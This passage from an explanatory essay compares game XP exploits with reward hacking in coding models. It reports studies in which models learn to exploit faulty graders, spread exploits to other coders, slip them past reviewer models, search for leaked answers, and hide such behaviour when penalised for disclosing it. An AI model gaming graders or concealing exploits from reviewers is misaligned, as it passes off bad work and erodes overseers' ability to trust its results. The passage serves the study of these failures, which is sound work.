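A reviewer can also inspect each piece of work before accepting it, as a game master can refuse to award XP for a silly plan. Hu and colleagues tested this with teams in which one model wrote a plan and another wrote the code. The planner had learned to exploit the faulty grader, and its plans led most of the coders to exploit it too.

In the first version of review, the researchers asked each coder whether its solution solved the problem or just got past the grader, then let it submit a revision. The question didn't mention any particular exploit. Every coder delivered fewer exploits, but most still delivered some.

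In the second version, a separate model reviewed the work and accepted or rejected it, which blocked most of the exploits. Most reviewers let more exploits through when they were also told that a solution had passed the faulty grader, so a reviewer works better without the result it is supposed to check. Reviewers given that result also accepted exploits from the strongest commercial models more often than exploits from models with openly available weights. If that pattern holds, review will get harder as coding models improve.

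Several reviewers let through almost no exploits when they could send work back for revision. But even the strictest also rejected genuine solutions, and this can matter more than it seems. Suppose that a reviewer catches 95% of exploits and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work:

| Exploits among 1,000 submissions | Exploits accepted | Honest solutions rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
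|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

When cheating is rarer, a larger share of the work the reviewer rejects is honest. EA faced this problem when it removed XP from suspected farms. Hosts of ordinary matches worried that they would lose XP too.

Strict review can also discard the best ideas, since an unfamiliar solution may look like a mistake, as AlphaGo's stone on the fifth line did. Dharna and colleagues argue for rigorous checks and human judgement to keep such discoveries and filter out failures. Unfamiliar moves are easier to judge in Go, because the final position shows who won.

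Passing tests is a poor substitute for review when agents share work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each task to one of four coders, based on their earlier work and their record on a faulty grader. Several coordinators gave more tasks to the coder that had learned to exploit the grader than to the same coder without that training. In another experiment, a model combined four coders' solutions into one. Exploits almost never reached the final version when an honest coder had also passed the tests, but with some models they often did when no honest coder had passed.

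These experiments used review to filter work and did not train the coders further. If a trainer used the reviewer's verdict as a reward, the reviewer would become another grader, and training would favour code that persuaded it.

### Patching a game and retraining a model

Sawyer was relaxed about the dispute over XP. In a comment that SqueakyCat reposted in January 2013, he wrote that a studio could easily decide late in development whether monsters should give XP. Abandoning character classes would have been a much bigger change. He planned to start with simple rules and adjust them when people's play, not their forum arguments, revealed a problem.

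Studios can also do this after release. When Bungie slowed down Destiny's loot cave, players noticed that it was no longer worth their time and left, so the studio only had to fix the rule.

After a trainer corrects a grader, the model still has the habits it learned from the old one. Further training with the corrected grader should weaken the habit of using an old exploit on tasks where honest attempts sometimes succeed. On those tasks, an attempt that uses the exploit scores below the average for its group of attempts, so the algorithm makes it less likely.

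On a problem that the model can't solve, every attempt earns 0. No attempt is below average, so the simple method changes nothing, and the exploit stays as likely as before. Models also tend to cheat on these hard problems. Gui's coding models, for example, searched for leaked answers on machines that held none. If they learned this in earlier training, as he suspects, they kept doing it after the flaw that rewarded it was gone.

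The trainer could subtract points for every exploit it detects, which would distinguish those attempts from honest failures. But undetected exploits would go unpenalised. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which penalising models for disclosing such behaviour led them to hide it.

Johnson believed that a player who had discovered an exploit could never forget it, and no patch can change what players know. A trainer, however, can delete the model and start again from a copy saved before the faulty training, though this means repeating the work and losing whatever else the model had learned since then. Restarting fails if the model's earlier training text described the exploit, because the saved copy will have learned about it too.
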